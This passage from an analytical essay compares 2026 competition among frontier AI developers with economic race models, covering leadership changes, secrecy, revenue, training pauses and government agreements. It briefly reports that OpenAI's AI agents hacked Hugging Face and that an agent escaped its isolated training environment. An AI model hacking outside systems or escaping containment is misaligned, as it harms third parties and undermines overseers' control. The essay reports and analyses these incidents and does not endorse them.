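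Frequent changes of leader fit the two-stage race of 1983, in which a breakthrough lets a follower overtake, and count against epsilon-preemption. But the index may exaggerate how often developers overtake each other. If two developers progress at the same speed and release new models in alternate months, first place on the index changes every month, even though neither developer's research overtakes the other's.

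Leads may also last longer in future. METR, which evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. If better models speed up the development of their successors, a small lead could widen by itself. An assessment of one company can't show whether leads are widening this way, because its rivals may be getting just as much help from AI.

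Developers that are well behind have kept going. Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models in October 2026 and had added the cheaper Muse Ember by November 9. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave the standard version of Muse Wonder 44 points on the index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, said on November 10 that xAI's upcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He also predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months (*Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...*, International Business Times UK, November 2026).

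This looks more like the laboratory races of Kassab and Xie (2025), in which followers carried on, than like the theory they tested, in which a follower two steps behind quits. But a company that keeps releasing models may no longer be trying to come first. Muse Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder, so Meta may do well by selling cheap models to customers who don't need the best. Developers that gave up also no longer appear in the rankings, the same problem that weakened the studies of disk-drive makers.

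### What rivals can see

A developer can test a rival's model once it is on sale, but not while the rival keeps it for internal use. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's safety rules. Rivals learned this because OpenAI chose to publish it.

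Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the November assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. This secrecy counts against the models in which rivals always know each other's position, including the 1985 race models. It fits the secret race in Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) and the version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model in which firms keep new AI models internal for a time.

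Anthropic's reason for the redactions also points to a drawback of disclosure that most of the models leave out. In those models, a firm that sees its rival's progress can respond to it but learns nothing that improves its own research. If details about progress also help rivals catch up, a developer has a reason to hide them even if it wants to reassure everyone about its pace. An outside evaluator can partly solve this problem. METR's published estimate still gave rivals an idea of how fast Anthropic was moving, without revealing the methods behind that progress.

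Developers could also adopt a common measure of progress. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's own scores. If developers reported such scores for unreleased models and somebody checked them, they could compare progress before deployment. None of this shows how long a rival takes to learn of an internal advance, and Fudenberg and Koh's results depend on that lag.

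### One prize and one finish line?

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, while OpenAI and Google were selling competing models. The figures come from a securities filing covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026). Revenue on this scale in a shared market fits models in which each firm's profit depends on its relative position, such as Fudenberg and Koh's. It counts against a literal reading of the patent race, which, like many of the models, gives everything to the winner.

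The same filing showed an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. Anthropic mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, and it had made an operating profit in the previous quarter. One quarter's accounts aren't enough to tell heavy investment by a growing company from the wasteful rivalry in the 1983 result, where level rivals use up the whole value of the prize by competing for it.

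Current revenue also doesn't rule out a much larger prize later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that half of the industry's final value goes to a single winner, and sales in 2026 are not evidence for or against this.

A patent race ends when somebody makes the invention, but AI development has no agreed end. The most likely candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei describing it as a broad spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data. At the other, models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks this last step may become possible soon and that no company should take it.

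The lack of a clear finish line in AI development fits Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which technology keeps advancing, better than it fits the race of Harris and Vickers (1985), in which both players know the distance to the finish. But belief in a finish line can still affect behaviour, because a developer that thinks its rival is about to gain a permanent advantage has the same reason to hurry whether or not it is right.

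### Who has slowed down

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused, but they did not commit their companies to anything. Events since July are better evidence, because some developers have held back part of their work.

In July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged in a petition that no lab could risk slowing down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a classic prisoner's dilemma. Within three weeks, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down on its own.

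OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were still on hold on August 18, though smaller runs and product work continued. Only days before, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would need no pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

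In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, no developer slows down alone. OpenAI's pause doesn't quite refute that model, because OpenAI bore part of the risk itself. Its agents had caused the break-in, and a second one could have led to lawsuits or lost customers. This is closer to the race in Han and colleagues (2019), where a setback hits only the developer that took the risk, than to a race where a disaster hits everyone equally. The pause therefore doesn't show that a developer would accept a loss mainly to protect others.

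The loss is also hard to measure. OpenAI said that the new safeguards came at "great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which doesn't include the value of the lost time. Even $15 million is only about two hours of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

In September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, this time after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Yet in mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra still ranked above Google's newest model. OpenAI evidently stayed near the front despite short pauses, which it would not have done in a race decided by the smallest slip. It is impossible to tell how much further ahead it would have been without the pauses.

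The heads of leading developers have also called for the whole industry to slow down. In July, Altman told reporters that pacing AI as models became more capable was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026) describes Hassabis as more cautious than the other two and says that the White House pushed back. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, but according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, getting every leading developer to agree was unlikely to be easy.

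### Six weeks, or two to three days

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

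Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay when rivals are so close. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Both judgements could be right, since a later release may lose customers without much changing when AI becomes dangerous. But if Anthropic loses only a few days of technical progress, the delay is weak evidence that it would give up a lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying, before the delay, that a lone pause would change who the front-runner was without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. A delay that sets technical progress back by only a few days probably won't even change the front-runner.

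In Anthropic's other experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones. This may matter more than the pretraining delay, which happens once, because the wait applies to every new model and its effects add up. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the rule lasted throughout the takeoff period, it would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

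OpenAI responded the same day. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, echoed Amodei's concerns and proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious labs would not fall behind. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

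One would expect an exchange like this in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where each firm would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. One would also expect it from firms that intended to keep racing, because they lose nothing by making a proposal without a limit or a penalty. Only seeing a developer slow down because a rival had would distinguish the two cases. Anthropic and OpenAI each gave their own reasons for slowing, and neither made its pause conditional on the other's.

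In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks the industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself, because Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his financial interests. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is less dismissive and grants that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing against its own interests.

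### What governments have agreed

The models suggest that a rule that covers every developer achieves more than one developer's restraint. The closest the United States has to such a rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab still gains as much as before by going faster.

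On December 3, 2026, the White House said that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Auditors could narrow the gap between what a developer knows about its models and what outsiders know, but that would help an agreement on pace only if the auditors also tracked capabilities and could report on them. Karpf's objection to voluntary monitoring applies here too. He argues that bank inspectors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

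Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. A binding speed limit on all firms, for example, would make it harder for a follower to catch up, which may be one reason leaders find it attractive.

Rules for American companies also don't cover China. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

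The talks are compatible with the "trust dilemma" of Katzke and Futerman (2024), in which both states would rather cooperate if they could rely on each other. But the talks don't show that either state would give up an advantage. An incident channel might keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it would not reveal how fast the other side was advancing. Avoiding such mistakes would matter if states deterred each other by threatening sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose.

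People who want a slowdown disagree about how much depends on China. According to Lifland, Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is compatible with his answer in January about a pause by every competitor. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then to negotiate. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

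### Is it a race at all?

The facts about prizes and followers lend some support to the view that "race" is the wrong word. AI developers sell rival products to many of the same customers, overtake one another every few weeks and earn money without being first, much as car makers do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes the usual case that such competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The word may also do harm by helping to start a race, because in the coordination problem that Tan's (2025) payoffs describe, a side that expects its rival to rush does best to rush too.

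Speed may have a benefit that the race models omit. Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, for instance by protecting infrastructure from rogue agents. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a more advanced frontier never makes anyone safer. Pachocki nonetheless called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd given the stakes.

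Competition can be dangerous even without a finish line or a single prize. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms earn profits throughout and nobody wins, but in the main example they still go further than either would like, because each loses customers if it stops first. The petition's signatories described this kind of pressure, whether or not "race" is the right word for it, and Amodei calls the competition a race when he explains why six weeks matter.

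Amodei also hopes to use competitive pressure to improve safety. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that responsible practices are possible, and the market pushes other companies to adopt them. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that a company could set the same example from second place. Amodei's account of recruitment gives this objection some support, because the other companies responded to a practice that attracted applicants rather than to a lead in capabilities.
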